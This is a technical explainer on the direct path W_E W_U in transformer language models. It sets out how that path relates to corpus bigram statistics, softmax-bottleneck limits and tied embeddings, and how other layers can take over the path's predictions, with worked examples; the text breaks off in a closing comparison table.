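# Direct-path bigram statistics in transformer logits: what the token-to-logit matrix W_E W_U can and cannot explain

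## What is the direct path from token to logit?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that starts with a list of numbers representing the current word or word fragment. Each layer adds its own list to the total, and a final matrix turns the total into scores for what comes next. Because the layers only add to the starting list, part of every score comes from that list alone, and this part is called the direct path. It amounts to a table with one score for each pair of current and next words, which makes it one of the simplest objects in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks into computations that people can follow.

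### The parts of a transformer

Transformers process text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes the common way to build this list. The method starts with single characters, merges the pair of tokens that most often occurs side by side in a body of text into a new token, and repeats this about 50,000 times. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

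The embedding matrix W_E has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, where d is the width of the model. Each position has its own residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. The sum starts with the current token's row of W_E. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position.

There are two kinds of layers. An attention layer moves information from earlier positions to the current one, and Nanda stresses that no other component moves information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer applies a nonlinear function to the stream at a single position. GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer.

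The unembedding matrix W_U comes after the last block and has one column of d numbers for each candidate next token. The model multiplies the final vector by a column, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that candidate's logit, its raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

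We grade a prediction by its surprisal, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A probability of one half gives 0.69 nats, and certainty gives zero. The average surprisal over a text is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

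Most transformers also apply layer normalization before a layer uses the residual stream, and again before the unembedding. This operation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that every step except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. The remaining division is by a single number for the whole vector, so it scales all the direct path's scores for the current token by the same factor and cannot reorder them.

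A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. A corpus bigram table gives the number of times token b comes right after token a in a training text, divided by the number of times a is followed by any token. This ratio is P(b given a), an estimate of the next token based only on the current one. Such tables are far older than neural language models, and they are the natural comparison for the direct path, which is computed by multiplying weights rather than counting text.

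### A model with no layers

Suppose someone removes every attention and MLP layer and leaves only the two matrices at the ends. Elhage and colleagues call this a zero-layer transformer. Write the current token a as a row vector with V entries, one per token in the vocabulary, all of them zero except for a 1 in position a. Multiplying this vector by W_E picks out row a of the embedding matrix. Multiplying that row by W_U gives V logits. Since matrix multiplication does not care where the brackets go,

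(token a × W_E) × W_U = token a × (W_E W_U) = row a of W_E W_U.

So for every text that ends in token a, the model's complete output is row a of a fixed V by V table, the direct-path matrix. Entry (a, b) is the logit of b after a.

An invented case with three tokens and a width of two shows the arithmetic. Let the embedding of "Barack" be (2, −1).

| Next token | Column of W_U | Logit after "Barack" | Probability | Surprisal if it occurs |
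|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | (3, 1) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0.981 | 0.02 nats |
| said | (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.018 | 4.02 nats |
| Barack | (−1, 0) | −2 + 0 = −2 | 0.001 | 7.02 nats |

The difference between two tokens' surprisals equals the difference between their logits, with the sign reversed. The tokens before "Barack" don't affect the calculation, because without attention no information from earlier positions reaches the current one.

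The order of the factors is a convention. When tokens are row vectors, the product is written W_E W_U, the order in which the model applies the matrices. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so they transpose both matrices and write the same object as W_U W_E.

Real models complicate this slightly in two ways. First, where a position vector enters the residual stream, as in GPT-2, it also goes directly to the unembedding and adds a second set of scores that depend on the position, not the token. The small models that Elhage and colleagues trained avoid this because they use position vectors only in the attention calculation. Second, the division in layer normalization rescales each row. In a zero-layer model without position vectors, the scale depends only on the current token, so it can be absorbed into the table. In a model with layers, the scale also depends on everything the layers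 add to the stream.

Hugging Face's documentation lists GPT-2's default settings as a vocabulary of 50,257 and a width of 768, which are the sizes for GPT-2 small. The direct-path matrix for this model has 50,257 × 50,257 entries, or about 2.5 billion, and would fill about ten gigabytes at four bytes each. W_E and W_U have only about 39 million entries each, and GPT-2 stores just one of them because its embeddings are tied, meaning that W_U is the transpose of W_E. The direct-path matrix therefore has about 65 entries for every stored number, so training cannot set each entry independently. Changing the embedding of "Barack" to raise the score of "Obama" will generally also change the scores of thousands of other tokens after "Barack".

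You can compute a single row of W_E W_U by multiplying one token's embedding vector by W_U, without writing out the whole table. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such products in factored form for this reason. They use the term "virtual weight" for any connection that the model never stores but that appears when you multiply out the matrices on either side of the residual stream. Each entry of W_E W_U is a virtual weight from an input token to an output logit.

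### Where the idea came from

Xu and Rudnicky (2000) described a close relative of the zero-layer model in *Can Artificial Neural Networks Learn Language Models?*, seventeen years before the transformer. They reported that their network predicted text better than standard statistical methods. It took a single input word and had no hidden units, the intermediate nonlinear elements that serve the same function as an MLP layer. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) wrote in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that this design limited the network to essentially unigram and bigram statistics, which are how common each word is and which word tends to follow which.

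Their own network had a longer memory, in most runs the four preceding words, and it contained a direct route as an option. Its logits were

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx),

where x strings together the learned feature vectors of the preceding words, b and d are constant offsets (this d is not the width), and the term with tanh, an S-shaped function, is a hidden layer. The term Wx carries word features to the output without passing through the hidden layer. It covers every word in the window, so only the block of W that multiplies the most recent word's features corresponds to the direct path of a transformer.

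Bengio and colleagues tested the network on the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of varied English. With the direct connections and no hidden units, it reached a perplexity of 310 on held-out text, or a loss of 5.74 nats (perplexity is e raised to the loss). With fifty hidden units, the perplexity fell to 268, or 5.59 nats. The best model built from counted word sequences reached 312, so the purely linear route, given four words of context, performed about as well.

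It was less clear whether direct connections help a network that also has a hidden layer, as the paper acknowledges. Without them, training took twenty passes through the data instead of ten, and networks with 30 features per word reached a slightly better perplexity (276 rather than 279). But the network without direct connections also had twice as many hidden units, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the connections themselves. The paper suggests that direct connections add a little capacity and let the network learn the "linear" part of the mapping faster.

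The habit of reading a product of two embedding matrices as a table comes from a different line of work. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, analysed word2vec, a popular program that learns one vector for each word and another for each context word near it. People generally kept only the word vectors, but Levy and Goldberg multiplied the two sets together and worked out what the entries of the resulting table would be if training succeeded perfectly. For word2vec's usual training method, each entry is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, minus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how often two words occur together relative to how often they would if they were independent. For a related method, noise-contrastive estimation, each entry is the logarithm of the probability of a word given its context, minus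 a constant.

Elhage and colleagues cite this work as a parallel to the zero-layer transformer and call the table a log-likelihood matrix, but that description strictly fits only the second method. Levy and Goldberg also take contexts from a window on both sides of a word, whereas a language model predicts only the next token. Their result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every entry to take its own value. On English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, vectors of 100 numbers left the training objective 31% away from its optimum in the basic setting, and vectors of 1,000 numbers left it 7% away.

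Elhage and colleagues added an account of where this table fits in a full transformer. Multiplying out a transformer's layers expresses its logits as a sum of terms, one for each route from input to output. Every such sum includes a term of the form W_E W_U, which they named the direct path. They noted that much of the mathematics was not new and credited Dong and colleagues with an earlier derivation of the same expansion.

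They concluded that W_U should not be expected to invert W_E, although the word "unembedding" suggests that it does. If it did, the product W_E W_U would be the identity matrix, and the direct path would favor repeating the current token. Text rarely repeats a token immediately, so a model trained to predict text has little use for such a matrix. More recently, *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's embedding with its own unembedding in several models without tied embeddings and found the two vectors largely orthogonal, which puts the entry for a token followed by itself near zero. In models with tied embeddings, that entry is the squared length of the token's vector, so it is positive unless the vector is zero.

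### Two claims about larger models

Elhage and colleagues write of the direct path in models with layers, "The only thing it can affect is the bigram log-likelihoods." For a given current token, such as "Barack", the direct path adds the same row of scores to the logits whatever came earlier, up to the scale factor from layer normalization.

For a given input token, the direct path adds the same amount to each logit in every context, but its effect on the probabilities depends on the logits from the rest of the model. Suppose it adds 2 to the logit of "Obama" and nothing to the others. The odds of "Obama" then rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, in every context. If the probability would otherwise have been 1%, it becomes 7%; if it would have been 50%, it becomes 88%.

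The paper also claims that in a larger model the direct path will not match bigram statistics exactly, because other components predict part of them too. Instead, it holds "a kind of 'residual'", meaning the part that the other components leave unpredicted (this is separate from the residual stream). The paper suggests that this remainder often consists of pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A rule can predict that a surname is likely after a first name, but the particular surname has to come from somewhere else, and a table of pairs is a natural place to store it.

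The claim about reach follows from the algebra, but the claim about content is a hedged observation ("seems to often help") supported by an example and no measurement. The direct path can contribute only what depends on the current token, but MLP layers can contribute this too, because they also receive the current token's embedding and can compute a function of it. The bigram statistics a model has learned may therefore lie largely outside W_E W_U. Experiments would have to determine how much of the output W_E W_U accounts for in a model with a dozen layers or more, and when in training its entries take shape.

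In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and found that the largest entry in the row for the token "IN" was for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Individual entries can therefore be misleading, and one that matches a real phrase, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama", may not be typical.

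## What would a model with only this path learn?

A zero-layer transformer can only look up a row of W_E W_U, so training it amounts to filling in that table. Elhage and colleagues note that the best table approximates the logarithms of the corpus bigram probabilities. A short calculation shows why and gives the lowest loss such a model can reach. Real models can fall short of this because their width is far smaller than their vocabulary and many use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

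### The best table

Let P(a) be token a's share of the training text, P(b | a) the corpus probability that b follows a, and Q(b | a) the probability that the model gives to b after a. The model's loss is its average surprisal,

loss = −Σ_a P(a) Σ_b P(b | a) log Q(b | a).

Suppose for now that every entry of the table can take any value. Each row then contributes to the loss separately, and the average surprisal after token a splits into two parts:

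−Σ_b P(b | a) log Q(b | a) = −Σ_b P(b | a) log P(b | a) + Σ_b P(b | a) log [P(b | a) / Q(b | a)].

The part without Q is the entropy of the tokens that follow a, which depends only on the text. The part with Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same (Gibbs' inequality), so the best row reproduces the corpus row exactly. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives the general version of this result, with whole contexts in place of single tokens.

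It remains to find the logits that produce these probabilities. Setting entry (a, b) to log P(b | a) works, and so does adding any constant to the whole row, because the softmax cancels it. Nothing else works. The difference between two logits in a row is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so two rows that give the same probabilities have the same differences, and can differ only by a constant. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, prove this for softmax models in general. So at the optimum

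entry (a, b) = log P(b | a) + a constant for row a.

You can compare entries within a row, but comparing two entries in the same column means little until you have fixed the constants.

This example uses an invented text that contains only the words "very", "good" and "bad" and has 200 pairs of adjacent words. The three numbers in each cell below are for "very", "good" and "bad" as the next word.

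| Current word | Counts | Probabilities | Log-probabilities | Logits after adding a constant | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | 50, 25, 25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.69, −1.39, −1.39 | 0.69, 0, 0 | 1.040 nats |
| good | 40, 5, 5 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.22, −2.30, −2.30 | 2.08, 0, 0 | 0.639 nats |
| bad | 10, 20, 20 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | −1.61, −0.92, −0.92 | −0.69, 0, 0 | 1.055 nats |

To check the row for "good", raise e to the power of each logit. This gives 8, 1 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives back 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Half of the pairs start with "very" and a quarter with each of the other words, so the best possible loss is

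0.5 × 1.040 + 0.25 × 0.639 + 0.25 × 1.055 = 0.943 nats.

A model that ignored the current word and always predicted the overall word frequencies would have a loss of 1.040 nats, while one that gave every word equal probability would have a loss of 1.099. Knowing the current word lowers the loss by about a tenth of a nat here.

### The floor

The 0.943 nats is the conditional entropy of the next token given the current one. No choice of weights can give a zero-layer model a lower loss on this text. A model can do better only by using earlier tokens, for instance if "very" usually leads to "bad" when the word before it was "good". Knowing more of the preceding text never raises the conditional entropy, and any drop is the most that attention can lower the loss compared with a perfect bigram table.

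Most token pairs never occur in real text, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Finite logits can bring a pair's predicted probability close to zero but never exactly to zero. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarizes earlier findings on gradient descent in linear models with fixed context vectors. In these models, the logit differences among tokens that can follow a context settle at their log odds, while the weights keep growing in a direction that separates these tokens from those that never follow. On that account, the entries for pairs that never occur keep falling relative to the others without reaching a final value.

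Full transformers do not match the corpus bigram table very closely, even when the current token is their only input. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared corpus counts with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models with available training data. For one-token inputs, the corpus distribution is a row of the bigram table. The typical gap between that row and the model's prediction was moderate, and in the larger models it shrank only moderately over training. Izzo suggests that such inputs contribute too little to the loss for the model to learn them exactly, which is plausible for models that read 2,048 tokens at a time. A zero-layer model always predicts from the current token alone, so it can lower its loss only by fitting the bigram table.

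### Fewer dimensions than tokens

The calculation above let every entry vary freely, but W_E W_U doesn't allow this. Each of its rows is a sum of the d rows of W_U, weighted by the d numbers in the current token's embedding. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of vectors whose weighted sums can produce all its rows, so W_E W_U has rank at most d. *Representational Capacity* gives typical widths d of 768 to 8,192 and typical vocabularies of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens.

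A low rank does no harm if the text is regular enough. In the three-word example, "good" and "bad" are equally likely after every word, so each row of logits is a multiple of the single pattern (1, 0, 0). A model of width one can represent the table exactly, with embeddings 0.69, 2.08 and −0.69. If "bad" were twice as likely as "good" after the word "good", but still equally likely after the other two words, the model would need a width of two. A width of V − 1 is enough for any table without zero probabilities, because adding a constant to each row of logits can turn one column into zeros without changing the probabilities.

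Yang and colleagues found the corresponding limit for every model that ends in a softmax, which they called the softmax bottleneck. They arranged the true log-probabilities of a language in a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. If d is less than this matrix's rank minus one, the model gets the distribution wrong for at least one context, however powerful the network below the unembedding is. Conversely, a large enough d allows an exact fit, assuming the network can produce any vector it needs for any context. That assumption is an idealization for a deep model, but it holds exactly for an untied zero-layer model, because each context is a single token with its own freely adjustable row of W_E.

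The limit matters only if real language has high rank, and Yang and colleagues hypothesized that it does. "Korea" is a likely word after "north" in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history, and they doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could combine into all such distinctions. They tested the idea with a "mixture of softmaxes", which averages the probabilities from several softmaxes and is therefore not subject to the rank limit. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the log-probabilities of an ordinary model of width 400 had a measured rank of 400. The mixture's rank was 6,467 with 3 softmaxes and 9,981 with 15, and its perplexity fell from 58.6 to 56.0. The mixture did not help models that predict single characters, where rank is not a constraint.

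This is decent evidence about language models in general but weaker evidence about a bigram table. "North" has a single row in W_E W_U whatever the topic, so the differences between topics that Yang and colleagues had in mind cannot raise the rank of that table. The table could still need a rank near V, but they did not measure this. In their case study, the ordinary model often made similar predictions after the same preceding word regardless of the wider context, while the mixture varied them. This suggests that limited rank harms the use of wider context first.

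### Which entries a narrow model gets right

A model that can't fit the whole table has to spread its errors somehow. Consider one token, with W_U held fixed, and choose the embedding that minimizes the loss. At the minimum,

Σ_b Q(b | a) u_b = Σ_b P(b | a) u_b,

where u_b is the column of W_U for token b. In words, the average unembedding vector is the same under the model's predictions as under the corpus probabilities. That makes d equations for V − 1 free probabilities, so the model matches d averages of the distribution, and most of its details can be wrong. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) uses these conditions to show that the lowest attainable loss falls as d grows. It reaches the entropy once d equals the size of the vocabulary, provided that W_U has full rank.

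When W_U can change too, rows compete for its d patterns, and frequent tokens have the advantage. Applied to a zero-layer model, the formula that Godey and Artzi give for the gradient makes the slope of the loss for entry (a, b)

P(a) × [Q(b | a) − P(b | a)].

An error after a token that makes up 1% of the text therefore pulls on the weights a thousand times as hard as the same error after a token that makes up 0.001%. One can go a step further and ask what an error costs. If the logits in row a are off by small amounts δ(a, b), with average δ̄(a) under the corpus probabilities, expanding the loss gives

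extra loss ≈ ½ Σ_a Σ_b P(a) P(b | a) [δ(a, b) − δ̄(a)]².

The product P(a) P(b | a) is the share of all pairs in the text that are a followed by b. So the best narrow table is roughly a low-rank approximation to the log-probabilities, with each squared error weighted by how often the pair occurs. The table is nearly right for common pairs, and most of the error falls on rare ones. This approximation breaks down for pairs that never occur. Their logits can take any sufficiently low value with almost no effect on the loss, but logits that are too high raise the loss by roughly the probability the model assigns to those pairs.

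Frequency is not the only factor, because common tokens also tend to have many successors. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, studied contexts that have k equally likely successors and no others. If the embeddings are unrestricted, a model can represent every such distribution if and only if its width is at least 2k, assuming a vocabulary somewhat larger than 2k. The representation becomes exact only in the limit as the logits are scaled up. For a model of GPT-2 small's width, 768, the maximum k is 384. By this measure, "the" is hard to represent because it can precede thousands of words, while a name with a handful of likely successors is easy.

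Zucchet and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained models. They trained a four-layer transformer on text generated from the three-word statistics of TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories, so that they knew the correct probabilities. Among equally common contexts, the model's predictions were worse for those with more possible successors. It consistently gave too much probability to words that never followed. Widening the embeddings improved predictions in the ambiguous contexts but hardly changed them in contexts with one certain successor, as one would expect if width were the constraint. Izzo found that in natural text, even contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times were fitted badly when their successors were varied. In the largest Pythia model, the rank correlation between the entropy of the successors and the size of the error was 0.81.

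### How binding is the limit?

Later work mostly suggests that the bottleneck restricts what a model can represent less than Yang and colleagues feared. Godey and Artzi prove that a width of two is enough to represent the most likely next token's probability to any precision, for any vocabulary size. This works because the tokens' unembedding vectors can be placed at different points on a circle. Each vector then has a larger dot product with its own direction than any other vector does, so scaling up an embedding in that direction makes the softmax as certain of that token as you like. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the result to the top m tokens and shows that even a random output matrix can get their probabilities right for rather large values of m.

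Izzo tested the high-rank hypothesis directly. He took about 84,000 contexts from Pythia's training data and fitted their corpus distributions with a logit matrix constrained only to rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fit was far closer than that of any trained Pythia model, including the largest, so the bottleneck cannot explain most of those models' errors on this sample. Izzo cautions that the models made about 300 billion predictions in training and that the low-rank structure might not hold in a larger sample. Half of the sampled contexts also had a successor entropy below about 0.24 nats, which usually means that one next token is nearly certain, and a small width is enough for such contexts.

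There is also evidence on the other side. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, blamed the bottleneck for a decline in performance late in training in some small models, mostly those with fewer than 1,000 dimensions. In a more recent paper, Godey and Artzi attribute the problem to learning rather than representation. During training, the error signal for V logits must pass back through W_U, which has only d dimensions, to reach the rest of the model. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and other model families, this step removes 95% to 99% of the signal's size. Godey and Artzi also trained versions of a two-billion-parameter model that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The rank-4,096 version reached the rank-32 version's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training text.

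One of their experiments suggests that a model can fail to learn a bigram table even when it is able to represent it. Each sequence in the experiment's language, "SpamLang", repeats a single symbol, so every token predicts itself. A bigram table could describe this language completely, and the circle construction solves the task with a width of two. Yet a transformer of width 576, with 106 million parameters besides its embeddings, learned it less well as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 symbols no learning rate they tried worked properly.

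*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as "partly" impeding expressivity in practice, which seems about right. For W_E W_U, the theory suggests that a typical model is wide enough to represent each token's most likely successors, but should make errors in the long tail of words that can follow a common word. None of these experiments fitted the bigram table of a real corpus on its own, so it is still unknown how much a width of 768 increases the loss on such a table.

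### One matrix at both ends

In a tied model, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so entry (a, b) of the direct-path matrix is e_a · e_b, the dot product of the two tokens' embeddings. This restricts the matrix in ways that increasing the model's width cannot fix. The derivation below is original to this report and assumes a zero-layer model without layer normalization.

Since e_a · e_b equals e_b · e_a, the matrix is symmetric. Let Z_a be the denominator of the softmax for row a. Then

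Z_a Q(b | a) = exp(e_a · e_b) = Z_b Q(a | b).

Dividing each Z by the sum of them all gives a set of token frequencies π that satisfies

π(a) Q(b | a) = π(b) Q(a | b).

A process that picks each token using only the one before is a Markov chain, and a chain that satisfies this equation is reversible. In a long text generated by the model, π gives the frequency of each token, and the pair a, b occurs as often as the pair b, a, so the bigram statistics are the same when the text is read backwards. English doesn't have this symmetry, since "of the" is common and "the of" hardly ever occurs. The three-word example doesn't have it either, since "very good" occurs 25 times and "good very" 40 times.

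Some models add a bias to the logits, a fixed score c_b for each candidate b. The bias changes the chain's token frequencies, but the chain stays reversible because multiplying Q(b | a) by exp(c_a) Z_a now gives exp(c_a + c_b + e_a · e_b), which is the same when a and b are swapped.

The simplest text that defeats a reversible model is the cycle a, b, c, a, b, c and so on. Applying the equation to each pair in turn shows that

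Q(b | a) Q(c | b) Q(a | c) = Q(c | a) Q(b | c) Q(a | b).

To predict the cycle, the left side would have to be close to 1 and the right side close to 0. But the probabilities of the forward and backward steps out of each token add up to at most 1, so neither product can exceed 1/8, and the loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.69 nats. An untied table could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Symmetry is only half of the problem. The squared distance between two embeddings cannot be negative, so

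e_a · e_a + e_b · e_b ≥ 2 e_a · e_b.

Raising e to the power of both sides and dividing by Z_a Z_b gives

Q(a | a) Q(b | b) ≥ Q(b | a) Q(a | b).

An output bias again makes no difference, since it multiplies both sides by the same factor. The inequality holds because W_E W_Eᵀ is always positive semidefinite. For any row vector x, the number x W_E W_Eᵀ xᵀ is the squared length of x W_E, so it is at least zero.

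Symmetry alone would allow a tied model to learn strictly alternating text (a, b, a, b), which is perfectly reversible. The inequality rules this out, because alternation needs its right side to be near 1 and its left side near 0. The best a tied model can do is give each of the two tokens probability 1/2 at every step, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. The inequality also makes the three-token cycle harder to learn. Multiplying it over the three pairs of tokens shows that the product of the three repeat probabilities is at least as large as the product of the three forward probabilities. Together with symmetry, this limits the forward product to 1/27, so the loss is at least log 3, or 1.10 nats, the same as guessing evenly among the three tokens.

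For ordinary text, the inequality is more useful when written as odds. The odds of b against a are at least as high after b as after a. Suppose a tied model makes "Obama" 50 times as likely as "Barack" after "Barack". After "Obama", it must then make a second "Obama" at least 50 times as likely as "Barack".

Layer normalization loosens both limits. Its division breaks the symmetry because it scales e_a · e_b by different amounts in row a and row b. But the division alone cannot produce either extreme case, because multiplying a row by a positive number doesn't change the order of its entries. Predicting the cycle would still require e_a · e_b > e_a · e_c > e_b · e_c > e_a · e_b, which is impossible. Predicting alternating text would require e_a · e_b to exceed both e_a · e_a and e_b · e_b, which contradicts the inequality above. Subtracting the mean doesn't help, because it has the same effect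 as removing the mean from both embeddings.

The learned weights matter most because they can be negative. For example, suppose a model has width two, embeddings (1, −1) for a and (−1, 1) for b, and a learned weight of −1 for each entry. Normalization turns the vector for a into (−1, 1), which gives a logit of −2 to a and 2 to b. The model then predicts b after a, and a after b, each with probability 0.98, so it fits the alternating text well. If the learned weights also differ from one another, the table need not be symmetric even before the division, and a wide enough model can fit the cycle too. A tied model with layers, such as GPT-2, can also use its attention and MLP layers to compute bigram predictions that W_E W_U cannot hold.

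## What does the direct path mean once a model has layers?

When a transformer has layers, W_E W_U is still a term in the formula for its logits, but only one of many. Even with a single attention layer, a model can therefore predict every bigram perfectly while its direct-path matrix looks nothing like the corpus bigram table.

### One attention layer

Suppose the model has no MLP, biases or layer normalization. For a text of n tokens, let T be the matrix with n rows whose row i has a 1 in the column of the token at position i and zeros elsewhere. The residual stream then starts out as T W_E.

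An attention layer consists of several heads, which work independently and each add their own output to the stream. For every position i, head h computes a weight A_h(i, j) for each position j up to and including i. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head averages the vectors at these positions using the weights, then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix M_h, the product of the head's "value" and "output" matrices. After the layer, the stream is

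T W_E + Σ_h A_h T W_E M_h,

and multiplying by W_U gives the logits at every position:

T (W_E W_U) + Σ_h A_h T (W_E M_h W_U).

Each term contains a V by V table. In a head's term, the matrix A_h to the left of T mixes the positions. The direct term has nothing in that place, which amounts to an identity matrix I, and Elhage and colleagues write the term as Id ⊗ W_U W_E to make this explicit. If t_j is the token at position j, the direct path's contribution to candidate b at position i is

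Σ_j I(i, j) × entry (t_j, b) of W_E W_U.

Since I(i, j) is 1 when j equals i and 0 otherwise, the sum reduces to entry (t_i, b), which doesn't depend on any other token in the text. Changing another token can affect a head's term, because the term then uses a different row of the head's table at that position. The head's attention weights can also shift, because they come from a softmax over all the positions the head can attend to.

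This second effect means that a head's term isn't linear in the tokens. To get around this, Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights fixed. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The direct term is linear even when the attention weights aren't fixed.

A second attention layer adds paths that go through two heads in turn, but it doesn't change the direct term. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that a network of L linear blocks, each of which adds its output to the stream, splits exactly into 2^L paths, one for every choice of which blocks to pass through. The direct path skips them all. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, counting attention and MLP layers separately, so it would have about 16.8 million paths if its blocks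 were linear.

### Adding an MLP

An MLP layer multiplies the stream by an input matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function f to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by an output matrix W_out. With one such layer after the attention layer, the logits at a position are

e W_U + h W_U + f((e + h) W_in) W_out W_U,

where e is the current token's embedding and h is the sum of the heads' outputs. The direct term e W_U survives unchanged. But the last term doesn't split into a part due to e and a part due to h, because f(x + y) is generally not f(x) + f(y). Take the simple function f(x) = max(0, x), and a neuron (one of the numbers that f acts on) that receives 1 from the embedding and −2 from a head. Its output is 0, although the two inputs would give 1 and 0 if they arrived separately.

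Elhage and colleagues point out that the calculation is still linear on either side of f, so only f itself cannot be expanded into a sum over paths. A neuron's input is a sum over the same paths as the logits of an attention-only model, and in the last MLP layer each neuron affects the logits through a fixed row of W_out W_U.

The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that direct weights from the embedding can mislead unless you also know what attention supplies. The paper re-expresses the model's MLP in terms of features, which respond to narrower kinds of input than single neurons do. One feature was active mainly on newlines in repeated declarations in computer code. Yet the newline token's direct weight into the feature was small, and the feature's strongest negative weights came from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplied similar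 amounts of input at newlines and at other whitespace, and the negative weights kept the feature inactive except at newlines.

Chen and colleagues use a generalization of Taylor series to split a nonlinear model into a sum of paths plus a remainder. The remainder is not zero in general, and the split depends on weights and an order of approximation that the analyst chooses. So a path through an MLP depends partly on the analyst's choices, while e W_U does not.

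### The right predictions from the wrong table

The three-word text from the previous section shows how layers can change the table. A zero-layer model of width one fitted that text exactly, with embeddings of 0.69 for "very", 2.08 for "good" and −0.69 for "bad", and W_U = (1, 0, 0).

If we now add a head that attends only to its own position and multiplies the embedding there by −2, the logits change sign. For a word with embedding e, the direct path adds e to the logit of "very" and the head adds −2e, for a total of −e. The embeddings must therefore have the opposite signs to produce the same logits as before.

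| Current word | Direct path | Head | Total logit of "very" | Probability from the direct path alone | Probability from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very | −0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| good | −2.08 | 4.16 | 2.08 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| bad | 0.69 | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The last column matches the corpus exactly, so this model's loss is at the 0.943-nat floor. The model's direct-path matrix is the ideal table with the sign reversed. An MLP that reads the embedding could replace the head. Two neurons with f(x) = max(0, x) can compute −2 max(0, e) + 2 max(0, −e), which equals −2e for any e.

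More generally, with one head that attends only to its own position, the logits are T W_E (I + M) W_U. The text determines the best value of this product (up to the row constants), but not how much of it comes from the direct path and how much from the head. In both versions of the example, the output depends only on the current token, but W_E W_U contains only part of it.

In a tied model, the layers may have to cancel the direct path. One example is strictly alternating text, which a zero-layer tied model cannot learn. If the two tokens have embeddings 2 and −2, the direct path adds 4 to the logit of a repeat and −4 to the logit of the other token. The same head as before adds −8 and 8, so the totals are −4 and 4, and the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9997.

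Trained models show signs of this. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads attend mainly to the current token and have a matrix M_h that reverses part of its input, and that some MLP neurons write roughly the opposite of their input. They suggest that these components may clear information out of the stream once the model no longer needs it. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found that the parameters sufficient for bigram predictions are mostly in the first MLP layer, which is also off the direct path.

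Real heads usually spread their attention over several positions, so how much the current token contributes through a head depends on the context. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, analyse this in a one-layer model with a single head. They call W_E W_U the "bias" table, B, and use D for the head's table. If the head attends equally to all positions, the logits for a token on its own are its row of B plus its full row of D. The token's own row of D has a weight of 1/2 at position 2 and 1/100 at position 100.

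The model's task is to spread its probability evenly over the tokens that have not yet appeared. In the solution that Zsámboki and colleagues constructed by hand, the direct path subtracts 1 from the current token's own logit, for every token but one. For a one-token input, the head subtracts VC, where C is the desired margin between allowed and forbidden tokens. With nine tokens and a margin of 10, the direct path subtracts 1 and the head subtracts 90. They also prove that in any model of this kind that handles one-token inputs correctly, B + D must have rank at least V − 1. The bound applies to the sum because B and D can't be separated using one-token inputs.

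### Four kinds of bigram statistics

"The model's bigram statistics" could mean any of these:

| Quantity | How to get it | When it matches the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus bigram table | Count pairs in the training text | Always, by definition |
| Direct-path matrix | Multiply W_E by W_U and apply the softmax to each row | In the best zero-layer model, if it is wide enough |
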